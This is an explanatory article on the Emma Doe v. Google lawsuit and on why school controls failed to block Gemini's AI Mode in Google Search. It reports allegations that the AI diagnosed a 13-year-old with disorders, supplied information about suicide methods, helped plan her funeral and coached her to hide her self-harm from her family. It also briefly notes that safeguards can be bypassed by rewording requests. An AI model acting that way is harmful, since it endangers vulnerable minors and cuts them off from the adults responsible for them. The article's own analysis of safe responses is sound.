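# The lawsuit over Gemini, a school Chromebook and a 13-year-old's suicide plan (Emma Doe v. Google, November 2026)

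## The lawsuit, the people and the products

*Emma Doe v. Google* is a lawsuit in California over an AI chat feature that a 13-year-old girl used on her school laptop. Her parents, who live in North Carolina, filed it in November 2026 against Google LLC and its parent company, Alphabet Inc. They allege that their daughter, a seventh grader, exchanged thousands of messages over several months with Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and that the replies helped her plan her suicide and funeral. Emma survived. (In the United States, anyone in crisis can call or text 988.) No court has ruled on the claims. Google spokesperson Jose Castaneda told the news agency AFP that the company was reviewing them and took the matter "very seriously", according to The New Indian Express' *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026).

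AFP called the suit the first known case to accuse Google of negligence over AI features on Chromebooks, the low-cost laptops that many schools hand out. The New York Times story quoted at length in Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks* (2026) called it "likely the first" to claim that Google had hurried AI into school products without telling parents of the risks. Other parents had already sued AI companies after their children died by suicide, but this case is new in that the child used the AI through her school. Emma's parents say they did not know she had access to Gemini, because her only access was through a computer that her school required her to use.

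### The family, the companies and the lawyers

The girl appears in the case as Emma Doe and her parents as John and Jane Doe. American courts customarily use the surname "Doe" for people who keep their real names out of the record. Her parents bring Emma's claims on her behalf because she is a minor. They sued in the Superior Court of Santa Clara County (case number 26CV507724). The family is from the other side of the country but can sue Google there because the company has its headquarters in that county.

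Two law firms represent the family. Julie Liddell, Andrew Liddell and Beth Huddleston work at the EdTech Law Center, which Julie Liddell founded and which brings cases against education technology companies. Will Horowitz and Omar Qureshi are from Qureshi Law, a trial firm in Los Angeles. Much of what the public knows about the case comes from the EdTech Law Center's web page *Emma v. Google* (2026), which contains the lawyers' own summary and press release. The page is advocacy, and the same site invites other parents to get in touch if a school computer has hurt their child.

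The family makes eight claims. Most treat Gemini as a product that Google designed badly, or supplied carelessly and without adequate warning. The rest include fraudulent concealment and a breach of California's Companion Chatbot Law, which since January 2026 has set safety requirements for chatbots that can meet a user's social needs.

A separate lawsuit over Gemini in schools followed about a month after Emma's, which concerns an injury to one child. Mion (2026), in *Parents file lawsuit seeking to block Google's AI tools in school systems*, reports that parents from eight states have sued Google in Texas to get Gemini out of classroom products. They object that students have no real choice about using the chatbot and that it harms their education.

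### The dates

Published accounts differ on when the suit was filed. The lawyers wrote in a press release on Wednesday, November 4, that they had filed it "today", and their case page gives the same date. Daily Pioneer's *Google faces lawsuits from parents of 13-year-old* repeats that date. AFP and The New York Times reported that the family filed on Monday (November 2). Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026), a short report from a small site that worked from the complaint, reconciles the two dates by placing the filing on November 2 and the announcement on November 4.

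The family filed on November 2. The later date is probably when the case was publicized and removed, meaning that the defendant transferred it from state court to federal court. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* puts the removal on that same Wednesday. A defendant who removes a case attaches the original complaint to the notice of removal. The file name of the copy on the lawyers' website includes the date November 4 and a label for the first attachment to the first docket entry, which is the label a removed complaint would get in federal court.

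The events behind the suit run from December 2025 to March 2026. Everything in the table before November 2026 is the family's allegation, except for the release of a new Gemini model.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Google releases Gemini 3 Flash, a new version of its model | Public fact |
| December 2025 | Emma begins heavy use of Gemini through Google Search on her school Chromebook | Allegation, in EdTech Law Center and Bot Mutiny |
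| February 13, 2026 | She starts a Google document with the title "Funeral" | Allegation, in Bot Mutiny |
| March 2026 | She is exchanging thousands of messages a month with Gemini | Allegation, in EdTech Law Center and Bot Mutiny |
| March 17, 2026 | The school's monitoring software flags the document, a warning reaches her parents, and her father intervenes | Allegation, in The New Indian Express and Bot Mutiny |
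| November 2, 2026 | The family files suit in Santa Clara County | Press reports |
| November 4, 2026 | The case moves to federal court, and the lawyers announce it | Law360; lawyers' press release |

Emma's parents say she was a straight-A student with no history of mental illness before December. On the evening of March 17, her mother, who was away from home, logged into Emma's school account and saw her daughter writing a suicide note. The parents took Emma for an emergency psychiatric evaluation, and she now has weekly therapy, according to the Times story.

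The family's lawyers contend that Google released Gemini 3 Flash early, in December, to catch up with competitors, and that it was less safe for young people than the model before it. They say Emma's heavy use began the same month. The timing matters to their argument, but it does not show which model wrote a particular reply or whether the older model would have answered differently.

### From the laptop to the model

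A student reaches the AI model through several Google products. Press coverage tends to call all of them "Gemini", but the case depends on the differences between them.

The Chromebook is a laptop that runs Google's operating system, and most of what a student does on it happens in a web browser. School districts in the United States buy Chromebooks in bulk and assign them to students, who often take them home. A student signs in with a school account, and the school's administrators set rules that apply to whatever she does while signed in.

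That account is part of Workspace for Education, Google's package of accounts and online apps for schools. heise online's *Secret browser monitoring of schoolchildren?* counts around two dozen Google cloud services that students use, including Gmail for email and Docs for writing. A student's files are stored on Google's servers, not on the laptop. Anyone who signs into the account from another computer can open a document and see what the student types as they type it, which is how Emma's mother could see the note while she was away.

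Administrators decide which apps the accounts can open, and they can turn YouTube or the Gemini app on for one grade and off for another. "Gemini" is the name of both a family of AI models, which take in text and generate a reply, and a standalone chatbot app that runs on those models and competes with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Emma's school had blocked both the Gemini app and ChatGPT, AFP reported, but it had not blocked Google Search.

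Google Search has two AI features, both of which run on Gemini models. AI Overviews are summaries that appear above the ordinary list of links when someone types in a query. AI Mode, which Education Week (2026) describes as a "chatbot-like tool" inside the search engine, gives written answers and lets the user ask follow-up questions. The family's lawyers say Emma started using AI Mode after it appeared one day in the results of an ordinary search, and that she never went looking for it.

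The lawyers' press release and many news stories refer to Emma's "Gemini chatbot", but the product in question is AI Mode. The difference may have been slight for a 13-year-old, since either one will hold a conversation about whatever she brings up, but it was important for her school. The school had turned off the Gemini app. AI Mode came as part of Search, and administrators have complained that Google gave them no way to disable it separately.

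### Google's reach in schools

The usual figure is that about 70% of American schools use Google's education products, but it deserves some caution. Poritz, reporting on a proposed class action over student privacy, attributes "nearly 70%" of US K-12 schools (kindergarten through twelfth grade) to the complaint, so that number comes from people who were suing Google. Dinzeo (2025), in *K-12 schools latest battleground in fight over Google's student data collection*, and heise online give almost the same figure. Both were also covering privacy suits against Google, and all three may be repeating one estimate.

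Counts of students are even vaguer. AFP and The New York Times report "millions" of children with Chromebooks. In PBS News' *Google's AI search features pose unacceptable risk to children, new report finds*, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families and schools, says "millions and millions of students" use Google's school tools. The same report says Google tools are in "thousands of schools worldwide", which must be a loose minimum, because 70% of American schools alone would be tens of thousands.

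None of these numbers measures students' access to AI Mode or their use of it, which is what the lawsuit is about. A school can use Google's email and documents without giving its students access to Search, and a student with access to Search may never open AI Mode. Google is best placed to say how many children could reach AI Mode through a school account in the winter of 2025–26, and how many of them used it as Emma allegedly did. The 70% estimate supports the narrower point that if Google's standard settings for schools were unsafe, the problem would extend beyond one district.

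### How to read a complaint

A complaint is the document that opens a civil case. In it, the plaintiff's lawyers set out what they say happened, which laws they think the defendant broke and what they want from the court. They must believe that evidence supports the allegations or is likely to emerge, but they do not have to prove anything yet. When they file, no judge has examined their account and the defendant has not answered it.

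The lawyers chose the quotations from Emma's chats to support their case, from what they say were thousands of messages a month by March. Bot Mutiny points out that the full record is not public, so an outsider cannot tell how often Gemini refused a request or directed Emma to a crisis line, or what came just before and after a passage that looks damning by itself. The lawyers may not have the full record either. They allege that Google lets adults with ordinary accounts see complete transcripts of their AI chats but withholds them on student accounts.

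Google says publicly that AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and against attempts to get around them. Andrew Liddell, one of the family's lawyers, responded in an interview with AFP that Emma could "keep going back over and over and over again" and that the safeguards were plainly not enough. Both statements can be true, because the safeguards could have worked many times and still failed in the exchanges that mattered. Only the full record would show how often they failed.

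AFP, The New York Times and Bloomberg all covered the case within days. Bloomberg's story also ran in Deccan Chronicle as *Google AI in School Triggered Teen’s Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (2026). All three relied on the complaint for what happened to Emma, so a detail about her that appears in several articles still has only one source.

Outsiders can easily check some parts of the family's account, such as the release date of Gemini 3 Flash or the presence of AI Mode in Google Search, but other parts depend on private records. For instance, the family's lawyers allege that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its co-founder Sergey Brin knew the new model was dangerous and released it anyway. Internal emails and test results could confirm or refute that, but the family would normally get these only in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant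 documents. Google may first ask a judge to dismiss the case. The judge would generally assume that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decide whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so the family could defeat the request without proving any of them.

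## What the complaint says Gemini told Emma

Emma talked with AI Mode from December 2025 to mid-March 2026. Her family's lawyers say that over those months a cheerful girl came to believe that she was gravely ill and then that she should die, and that AI Mode's replies made things worse. The lawyers have published a few of her messages and a summary of the rest. Google has neither confirmed nor disputed the details.

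### From a search result to thousands of messages

In the complaint, the lawyers describe Emma as a "happy 13-year-old girl" who earned excellent grades, played music and belonged to the Girl Scouts, AFP reports. AI Mode then came up in response to an ordinary search. The lawyers' public summary doesn't include that search or the first chats, so it is unclear whether Emma started with homework and gradually moved on to her feelings or told the chatbot about a worry almost immediately.

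Her use grew through January and February. By March, according to the EdTech Law Center, she was exchanging thousands of messages a month, late into the night and again as soon as she woke up. "Thousands" means at least 2,000 a month, or about 65 a day. The lawyers do not specify whether the count includes Gemini's replies. If it does, Emma sent about half of the messages. Many of the messages dealt with anxiety, depression and suicide, Deccan Chronicle reports. Many others may have been ordinary chat, as Emma herself wrote of asking the AI "random questions".

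As the chats became more frequent, the lawyers allege, Emma became convinced that she had several major psychological disorders and that suicide was her only way out. She started the document titled "Funeral" on February 13 and went back to it over the following month with Gemini's help, according to Bot Mutiny. She also asked about ways to end her life. The lawyers say Gemini advised her throughout on how to hide her distress and self-harm from the people around her. They call the period a "quiet spiral into a severe psychological crisis", and Law360 also quotes their phrase "life-threatening obsession". The public accounts give few other dates, so the order of these chats within February and March is uncertain.

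The lawyers' page quotes two of Emma's messages, and the New York Times extract on Slashdot adds a third message and one of her searches. These accounts don't quote Gemini's replies and describe them only with verbs the lawyers chose, such as "diagnosed", "helped" and "coached".

In an earlier case, the public could read the chatbot's messages too. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, after her son's suicide. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* reprints, from screenshots in that lawsuit, a message in which the chatbot asked the boy whether he had been considering suicide. For Emma's chats, readers have to infer from the lawyers' verbs what kind of replies Gemini might have given.

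### Standards for a safe reply

AI companies' public statements about how their chatbots should behave give a rough standard for judging the alleged replies. Google announced that it would direct Gemini users to a support hotline when a conversation points to a potential crisis, according to KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*. Google also says Gemini is designed not to encourage suicide or self-harm, according to *Google Gemini Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, a page for potential clients from the law firm Morgan & Morgan. OpenAI says it trained ChatGPT to direct people to professional help, but in the same statement, quoted by ABA Journal, it acknowledged moments when its systems "did not behave as intended in sensitive situations".

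These are company policies, not clinical guidelines, and the companies did not write them with seventh graders on school laptops in mind. Google's hotline announcement was about the Gemini chatbot and did not mention AI Mode. It came in March 2026 at the earliest, when Emma's chats were almost over, so it cannot show how Google had set up AI Mode that winter. But it does show what Google considers a reasonable response to a user in danger, and there is no obvious reason a child on a school account should get less.

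### Diagnosis

In their strongest language, the lawyers write that Gemini "diagnosed" Emma with multiple severe psychological disorders. Bot Mutiny's summary of the same part of the complaint says Gemini convinced her she had them, and the extract on Slashdot says she "had grown convinced" after using AI Mode. These versions describe different behavior. Telling Emma that she had major depression would be a diagnosis, but a worried 13-year-old could also diagnose herself from a reply that only listed the symptoms, as any health website does.

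Emma's own words give some support to the lawyers' version. She wrote, "appareantly i am probably severely depressed but no one knows," and added that she probably fit the criteria for inpatient psychiatric care. "Apparently" suggests that she was repeating something, and seventh graders don't usually talk about the criteria for hospital admission. She could have picked up both ideas from Gemini, or from an online questionnaire or a video.

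Diagnosing a mental disorder takes a clinician who can interview the patient, look into other explanations and follow up. A safe reply would have told Emma that a chatbot could not determine whether she had a disorder, taken her unhappiness seriously, and urged her to talk to a parent, a school counselor or a doctor. Morgan & Morgan lists two failings that bear on this allegation: giving mental health information "with unjustified confidence" and failing to account for the user's age. Emma's message in that conversation began by saying she was a teenager.

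### Questions about suicide

The lawyers' press release states that Emma asked Gemini how to end her life, and it names several methods she asked about. It does not state what Gemini answered. The public account of Gemini's answers is Bot Mutiny's summary of the complaint, which states that Gemini supplied information when she asked.

"Information" could mean anything from a warning that something is dangerous, with a hotline number beside it, to practical instructions. A system that gave a suicidal child practical instructions would have failed by any standard, including Google's own. A bare warning might have been clumsy but defensible. The public accounts leave out the wording of the reply, which would settle the matter.

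A safe response to such a question withholds any detail that would help her act, asks whether she is in danger now, and gives her a way to reach a human immediately. It does not have to end the conversation. Crisis counselors routinely ask people directly whether they are thinking about suicide, and a flat refusal can leave a frightened child with nobody to talk to.

Emma also searched for "what is a suicide note", according to the extract on Slashdot. A child might type that after seeing the phrase in a novel or a news story, and a short definition with a crisis line would be a reasonable answer. After weeks of messages about wanting to die, the same search is alarming. But a language model generates each reply from the text the product supplies to it, which normally includes the current conversation and may include nothing from earlier ones. If Emma opened a fresh chat, the model may have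 had only those five words. That would explain a bland answer, but it would not excuse Google if it had chosen to build a product for students that way.

### The funeral

Gemini allegedly gave Emma advice on writing a eulogy and suggested quotations and songs for the service. Each request is ordinary on its own and could come from a bereaved family or a 13-year-old who had just lost a grandparent.

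The extract on Slashdot also includes a message in which Emma told the AI, "I am planning my own funeral." If she wrote that before the suggestions came, in the same conversation, the system was helping a child with a plan she had openly described. The failure would be smaller if she wrote it later or in a separate chat, because the system would have responded to her requests without that context.

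A safe system would have stopped the planning at that sentence and asked about her safety. Some teenagers imagine their own funerals with no intention of dying, but a chatbot cannot tell them apart from those who do intend to die, and asking causes only a moment's awkwardness.

Google Docs keeps a dated history of changes to a document, and Google presumably has times for the chats, so it should be possible to reconstruct the order of events. If lines in the "Funeral" document appeared minutes after matching suggestions from AI Mode, that would support the allegation that Emma built the document with Gemini's help. The timing could also show how much of the document she wrote alone.

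### Secrecy

The lawyers allege on the EdTech Law Center's page that Gemini "coached" Emma to keep her family and friends from noticing her despair or self-harm. Their public summary does not include her requests or Gemini's replies.

This allegation is the hardest to explain away. A system could give facts about depression or songs for a funeral to the wrong person by mistake, because they are safe for most people who ask, but advice to a child on hiding self-harm from her family is unsafe for anyone likely to want it. Emma might instead have asked how to avoid worrying her mother, or how to get through a school day without crying, and received gentle advice that the lawyers now call coaching. That word is strong enough that the actual text should show whether it is accurate.

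Morgan & Morgan lists as a warning sign a chatbot that encouraged a child to rely on it "rather than a responsible adult". A safe reply instead helps the child choose one adult to tell and work out how to start the conversation. If she is afraid of her parents' reaction, it suggests a counselor, a relative or a crisis line.

Secrecy would also have made every other failure more dangerous. A mistaken diagnosis, for example, does less damage when a child repeats it to a parent who objects. Emma wrote that "no one knows", and her parents say they were unaware she had access to the chatbot.

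### Clear warnings and compulsive use

If the quoted messages are genuine, Emma had said by March that she was severely depressed and planning her funeral. The lawyers say the conversations continued. They write in the complaint, "At no time did Google's products issue an alert of any kind," according to Bot Mutiny. The alert that reached her parents came from the school's separate monitoring software.

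Their case page makes clear that they mean alerts to school staff or parents. A product can show a user a hotline number without alerting an adult, or the reverse, so the sentence leaves open whether AI Mode ever showed Emma a crisis line. KQED reports that Google promised a hotline in its announcement for the Gemini chatbot. Alerting adults goes further and has drawbacks, since false alarms are common and a child who expects to be reported may stop confiding in anyone. The case for alerts is stronger on a school account, where the school is already responsible for the child.

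At a minimum, a safe system would treat every message after an announcement like Emma's with caution, including a request for a sad song. Safeguards can weaken over a long exchange as earlier messages recede, and Morgan & Morgan says lawyers may examine whether Google's safeguards "worked consistently during long conversations". Emma's case would be a demanding test of that because it involves thousands of messages.

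Emma also asked Gemini "how do i stop my addiction of asking ai random questions" and "yapping" with it. Her lawyers present the message as a plea and do not include Gemini's answer.

Emma's description is close to a pattern found in a University of British Columbia study of heavy chatbot users, some of whom were caught in never-ending loops of question and answer. The university's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that the researchers examined 334 Reddit posts in which users called themselves addicted to chatbots or worried that they might be. They compared the posts with the recognized components of behavioral addiction, such as conflict and relapse. Other users in the study had become absorbed in role play or had grown attached to a chatbot as a friend or partner.

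Addiction to AI is not a clinical diagnosis. The study sampled people who already thought they had a problem, so it cannot show how common the problem is. Dongwook Yoon, the study's senior author, blames design decisions by some companies for "keeping users online regardless of their health or safety". This general criticism does not establish that Google designed AI Mode to hold Emma's attention.

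A good answer to her question would have been short. Gemini could have said that her worry was worth taking seriously and suggested that she tell a parent and keep the laptop out of her bedroom at night. Ending with an offer of more help or another question, as chatbots often do, would have undermined that advice by inviting her to keep chatting.

### Google's answer

In the remarks AFP published, Google's spokesperson said the company was reviewing the claims and took them seriously, but he did not address any particular chat. Google also says AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and against attempts to bypass those safeguards.

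That account does not describe the safeguards. AI companies generally train the model to decline certain requests, run separate programs that scan messages for signs of danger, and display a fixed panel with a hotline number when a scan finds any. Each of these can fail while the others work. Google has not said which of them AI Mode had between December and March, or whether they were stricter for students.

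The mention of bypassing may matter later because users sometimes get around a safeguard by presenting a request as fiction or rewording it until they get an answer. If Emma did this, Google could argue that she defeated its protections. In their public account, her lawyers don't say whether she did. But a distressed child can be expected to rephrase a question, and a product for schools ought to withstand that.

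Andrew Liddell, the family's lawyer, called the safeguards "obviously insufficient" because, over months, nothing stopped Emma from returning to the same subject an hour later. In the AFP story, he did not say how often, if ever, Gemini turned her away.

The lawyers' summary and the press reports described here quote no refusal or crisis message from Gemini. This is weak evidence that Gemini never sent one, because they quote only Emma's side of the chats. The lawyers also cite poor safety scores from KORA, an independent research project that tests how AI models respond to young people, but those scores come from test conversations rather than Emma's chats.

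### What the quoted messages can establish

A complete and authentic log would answer many of these questions. It would contain the exact words on both sides, with times, and show whether Emma or Gemini first brought up depression, whether a hotline appeared, and what happened in the minutes after it did. A handful of messages can establish much less, but if genuine, they show that Emma was in serious distress, told the system so in plain language, and wanted to use it less.

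The messages quoted in a complaint can leave out much of a conversation, as an earlier lawsuit over Gemini shows. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man, started using the chatbot for help with writing and shopping, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google responds to lawsuit alleging Gemini coached a man to kill himself* (2026). His father's lawyers allege that he came to see it as a conscious "AI wife" before he died by suicide in October 2025. They quoted messages in which he marveled at how real it seemed. Google responded that Gemini had identified itself as an AI and repeatedly directed him to crisis hotlines, according to Particle.news' *Wrongful-Death Suit Says Google’s Gemini Coached Suicide and Urged ‘Mass-Casualty’ Mission*.

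Both accounts could be accurate, since the passages about the "AI wife" leave out the hotline referrals that Google's statement mentions, and the statement leaves out the "AI wife". The referrals alone would not show that Gemini was safe. Fortune (2026) reports that the lawsuit also alleges Gemini drafted a suicide note for him. A hotline number does little good if the next reply continues the dangerous conversation. In Emma's case, the messages that followed each refusal would be more informative than the number of refusals.

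The lawyers' page also does not explain how they obtained Emma's messages, and they allege that Google withholds full transcripts on student accounts. If the quotations came from a search history, which preserves what a user typed but may not preserve the answers, that could explain why their summary includes only her side. The lawyers may instead have thought that a child's own words would be more persuasive in a press release.

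It is even harder to tell from the chats how Emma felt before December. Other people could see her good grades and busy schedule, but she wrote that no one knew how she felt. If she could hide a crisis from her family in March, she might have hidden a milder one in November. Her own recollection supports her parents' account. She wrote that "3 months ago i felt happy", which fits a change around December if she wrote it in March. But depressed people do not always remember their earlier moods accurately, and she did not say what caused the change.

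Emma's chats with Gemini increased along with her distress, which could have more than one explanation. Gemini's replies may have made a healthy girl ill, or she may have already been becoming ill and turned more and more to the chatbot, which made her worse. The timing of her first unhappy message, medical and school records from before December, and her friends' recollections would help show which explanation is right.

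## Why AI in Google Search stayed on when the school had blocked chatbots

Emma's school had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT, but neither block covered Google Search, which included AI Mode. Google's settings for schools had no switch for AI Mode that winter. A school could still block it with another company's web filter or browser extension, if staff noticed the problem and looked for a fix.

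### How a school blocks a chatbot

The simplest method for blocking a service works on Google's own apps. In the Admin console, the website where a school manages its Google accounts, an administrator picks a service from a list and turns it on or off for the whole school or for one group of accounts.

ChatGPT belongs to another company, so schools usually block its web address instead. Google's *Allow or block access to websites* describes two lists for Chrome, Google's browser. Students can open every address except those on the blocklist. The allowlist overrides the blocklist, so a strict school can block the whole web and then permit chosen sites. Many schools also buy a separate web filter, which checks each address a student requests.

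Schools can also set ages for accounts. According to the March 13, 2026 version of Google's help page on age settings, everyone at a primary or secondary school counts as under 18 unless an administrator marks the account otherwise. Students under 18 cannot use some services, such as Blogger, and get a limited version of others. For example, they can watch YouTube if the school allows it, but cannot post comments. Emma's account would have been labeled under 18 by default.

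AFP's story on the lawsuit does not say how Emma's school blocked the two chatbots. The standard ways are the console switch and an address filter, and neither would have affected AI Mode.

### Why the blocks missed AI Mode

The console switch for the Gemini app controls only the app. A student who opens AI Mode is using Google Search, which is a separate service in the console.

An address filter misses AI Mode for a similar reason. The Gemini app is at gemini.google.com and ChatGPT is at chatgpt.com. Netskope, a security company, explains in a customer guide that AI Mode does not use Gemini's address. Its requests go to google.com/search, like any other Google search, with "udm=50" among the codes at the end of the address. A filter that checks only the site's name will let them through. Many school network filters can see only the name, because encryption hides the rest of the address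 unless the school has set up the filter to decrypt it.

A strict allowlist, which permits only chosen sites, would not have helped, because a school would almost certainly include Google. AI Mode has a direct address, google.com/ai, according to Google's help page. A school could block that address without losing anything else, but students would still find the AI Mode button on the search page.

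Google's help page also mentions a "Dive deeper in AI Mode" link in AI Overviews. The button or this link could explain why the lawyers said the chatbot "just showed up" in Emma's search results. She would still have had to click on it. Common Sense Media's 2026 safety assessment, *Google Search*, notes that AI Overviews appear automatically but that users must click to enter AI Mode.

### What Google's settings offered that winter

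The console setting closest to an off switch was "Search and Assistant". Turning it off disconnected Search from the student's account but left Search itself available. According to Google's instructions to administrators, as they stood on March 6, 2026, users with the service off can still use some Search features, "including Lens and AI Overviews", much as if they had not signed in. (Lens is a tool for searching with a picture.) An April version of the help page on AI Mode adds that these users have no saved search history, but does not list AI Mode among the things they lose.

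Turning this setting off could even have weakened a student's protection. SafeSearch, which filters out most explicit content, is on by default for under-18 accounts signed into Search, but the school has to set it separately in Chrome for signed-out users. Google does not explain in its instructions whether the AI features would still treat a student as a child once her searches no longer used her account.

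Chrome has its own AI settings, which confused at least one administrator. On January 19, 2026, in the middle of Emma's alleged use, YakovVoloch (2026), in *Removing completely the Use AI mode from Google search widget*, asked a forum for organizations that manage Android devices how to remove AI Mode. The poster had already set two Chrome policies to block it, but the option remained in the search bar on google.com. The top answer was that the policies seemed to be working as intended. They govern the browser's own features, but the search bar is part of a web page that Google sends to the browser.

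A school administrator described the same problem in *Feature Request*, a Google developer forum post that was online by March 2026. The administrator had already configured the controls for the Gemini app. The school also wanted to restrict AI Mode, but Google's support staff confirmed that the console had no way to do so. The administrator objected that students could reach "the same chatbots" through an even more prominent button. A reply suggested blocking AI Mode on the network or through browser policy, but warned that this might interfere with regular searches.

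The post calls AI Mode a feature of Search Labs, Google's program for testing experimental features. That was wrong or out of date if students could use AI Mode without joining the program, but this doesn't affect the complaint about the missing switch. In *Block Google AI Mode*, McCleary made the same complaint to Lightspeed Systems, which sells web filters to schools, and asked the company to add an option because Google had none.

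According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the complaint alleges that Google built AI Mode and AI Overviews into Search "in a way that could not be turned off". That claim looks sound, at least as a description of Google's own settings. After tests between May and July 2026, Common Sense Media also concluded that these features could not be turned off, although it used family accounts rather than school ones. In August, Torney wrote in the organization's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* that no parent, administrator or student could turn off the AI in Search.

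When Common Sense Media published its findings, a Google spokesperson told Education Week that parents have controls "to turn Search off", which would also remove ordinary search results. In November the company said it could not separate AI from Search.

None of the dated evidence is from December 2025, when Emma's heavy use allegedly began, but Google probably didn't offer a switch for AI Mode then. If it had, it would have had to withdraw the switch within weeks, and the administrators who complained would probably have mentioned the withdrawal.

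### The age rules

AI Mode was at first a product for adults. Google introduced it in March 2025 through Search Labs, according to Search Engine Land's *Google begins testing AI Mode while rolling out Gemini 2.0 AI Overviews*. At the same time, Google opened AI Overviews to teenagers and stopped requiring a login to see them. That spring, it dropped the waiting list for AI Mode but limited the feature to people in the United States aged 18 and older, according to Tech Edition's *Google expands AI Mode with new features and wider access*. On July 2, 2025, Google announced AI Mode for American Workspace accounts, which PPC Land described as a change for business users.

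By April 2026, Google's help page on AI Mode no longer gave a general minimum age, and Google had not added one by June. The page still listed a few extra features as adults-only, such as image generation and personalized answers, and gave a minimum age of 13 for an experimental version in Search Labs.

The public record does not show when Google dropped the limit. The Next Web reports that Google opened AI Mode to everyone "immediately, including education accounts", but that cannot be right if AI Mode was at first for adults only and came to Workspace accounts months later.

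A school administrator would be more likely to check the page on age settings, which did not mention AI Mode in March 2026. According to that page, students under 18 could see AI Overviews in some countries but could not use Search Labs or any Google service that lacked its own on-off control. Google's *“AI Mode” in Search Labs* also excluded school accounts from the experimental version of AI Mode.

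An administrator who read all this could reasonably have concluded that AI Mode was unavailable to students. The rule about services without a control apparently did not apply because AI Mode was a feature of Search, which had some form of control. By August Google had rewritten the page's entry on Gemini in Classroom, its tool for assignments, but had not changed the lines on AI Overviews and Search Labs.

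If the family's dates are right, a 13-year-old was using AI Mode through a school account in December 2025. Google may have dropped the age limit for school accounts by then, or the limit may still have been in place but failed to stop her, which could happen if Google did not connect her searches to her account. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Says AI Mode Rolling Out To Workspace Accounts* reported in July 2025 that AI Mode did not yet work with a Workspace account but did work when its writer was signed out of Google.

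Emma's school could have made AI in Search more likely to stay on if it had turned off the "Search and Assistant" setting as a precaution. With that setting off, Google would have handled her searches much like those of an anonymous visitor, and an age rule tied to her account might not have applied. The public accounts of the case don't say which setting the school used.

### One query, layer by layer

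Suppose a seventh grader types "why am i always tired" into Google on her school Chromebook, reads the AI Overview and clicks through to AI Mode to ask more. The table shows how each control a school might have had in early 2026 would have affected her query on its own.

| Control | Does she get an AI Overview? | Can she continue in AI Mode? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app switched off | Yes, because she has not opened the app | Yes, for the same reason |
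| ChatGPT's address blocked | Yes, because she is on google.com | Yes, for the same reason |
| Account labeled under 18 | Yes, where Google offers them to students | Apparently yes, since Google's page on age settings has no rule against it |
| SafeSearch on | Yes, because the query is not explicit | Yes |
| Search and Assistant off | Yes, as if signed out | Yes, without saved history |
| Chrome's AI Mode policy set to block | Yes | Yes, through the search page |
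| Filter or extension that blocks "udm=50" | Yes | No |
| Extension that removes AI Overviews | No | Yes, through the AI Mode button |
| Google Search blocked | No | No, and she loses ordinary results as well |

Emma's school had at least the first two controls, and the under-18 label would have applied by default. All three would have let this query through. They would have worked as intended if the student had tried to open ChatGPT or the Gemini app, so a routine check of the blocked sites would not have revealed the problem.

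Only the measures in the last three rows stop either feature. Blocking Search stops both, but few schools would accept losing it. Amanda Bickerstaff of the organization AI for Education asked in The Next Web, "What are you going to say? That kids can't search the web?" The other two measures require the school to add software or rules itself.

### Blocking AI without Google's help

The marker in AI Mode's address makes it fairly easy to block. Broadcom's *Edge SWG policy to block AI Mode search in the Google search* gives customers of its web filter a short rule that blocks any Google search whose address contains "udm=50". Ordinary searches do not contain it, so they still work. Broadcom says the rule should work "as of now", but Google can change its addresses at any time.

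Someone who works at a school published an even simpler tool under the name antiproduct, a Chrome extension called *Replace Google AI search with basic web search*. When a student clicks on AI Mode, the extension changes the marker to "udm=14", and Google returns plain web results. The developer wanted to stop students from searching for a question and getting the answer from AI Mode. Version 1.0 is dated February 5, 2026, in the listing. The extension had 4,000 users in mid-April and 10,000 by the end of that month, according to a later copy of antiproduct's page.

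This extension does not remove AI Overviews, which are harder to block by web address because they appear on the same page as the ordinary results. A tool has to hide or remove part of the page, which the developer notes other extensions do.

Los Angeles, the country's second-largest school district, has now blocked both AI Mode and AI Overviews for its students. Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey (2026), in *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI*, report that the district disabled AI Mode on students' devices at the start of the school year and left it on for staff. AI Overviews disappeared in mid-November, within days of a school board committee meeting where parents had raised the issue.

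The district has not explained how it removed AI Overviews. Ortutay and colleagues think it probably used a third-party tool, and Merod (2026) also writes in *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?* that the district reportedly used a third-party app. Fairfax County in Virginia developed its own plug-ins to remove the summaries from students' searches.

Emma's school could probably have blocked AI Mode too. It already ran third-party monitoring software, so it had some experience with outside tools, and antiproduct's extension required no special expertise. But the extension's listing is dated about two months after Emma's heavy use allegedly began and eight days before she allegedly started the "Funeral" document. To protect her from the beginning, the school would have needed a filter rule or another extension by December. Los Angeles acted much later, when AI in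 Search had become a public controversy.

The block would also have had to work at Emma's home, since her lawyers describe sessions that ran late into the night. A filter on the school's network does not cover a laptop on a family's Wi-Fi, but an extension installed through her school account or a filter running on the Chromebook itself would have covered hers.

Blocking only AI Mode would have left AI Overviews in place but removed the feature at the center of the lawsuit. Emma could still have searched for the same things, but it would have been much harder to exchange thousands of messages with the results page.

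### A bypass or a known gap

In a press release on the EdTech Law Center's page, Emma's lawyers say that Google "snuck" Gemini into schools. They argue that the school made its wishes clear by blocking the two best-known chatbots, and that Google overrode those wishes by offering a chatbot through a service students could hardly do without. Google let the school turn off the Gemini app but not AI Mode. Complaints from other administrators strengthen this argument, because those administrators had found the feature, asked Google for a way to turn it off and learned that there was none.

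The opposing argument is that the school could have closed the gap. Google had announced AI Mode for Workspace accounts five months before December, and the button was visible on the search page. Google has not made this argument publicly in Emma's case, but it has a basis in the workarounds that other schools found. In an earlier case, a Utah family sued over pornography that their child reached on a school Chromebook. Straight Arrow News' *How a lawsuit against Google could impact tech giants and school districts* quotes a consultant, Bill Hartzer, as saying that both Google and school districts are technically able to restrict what students see.

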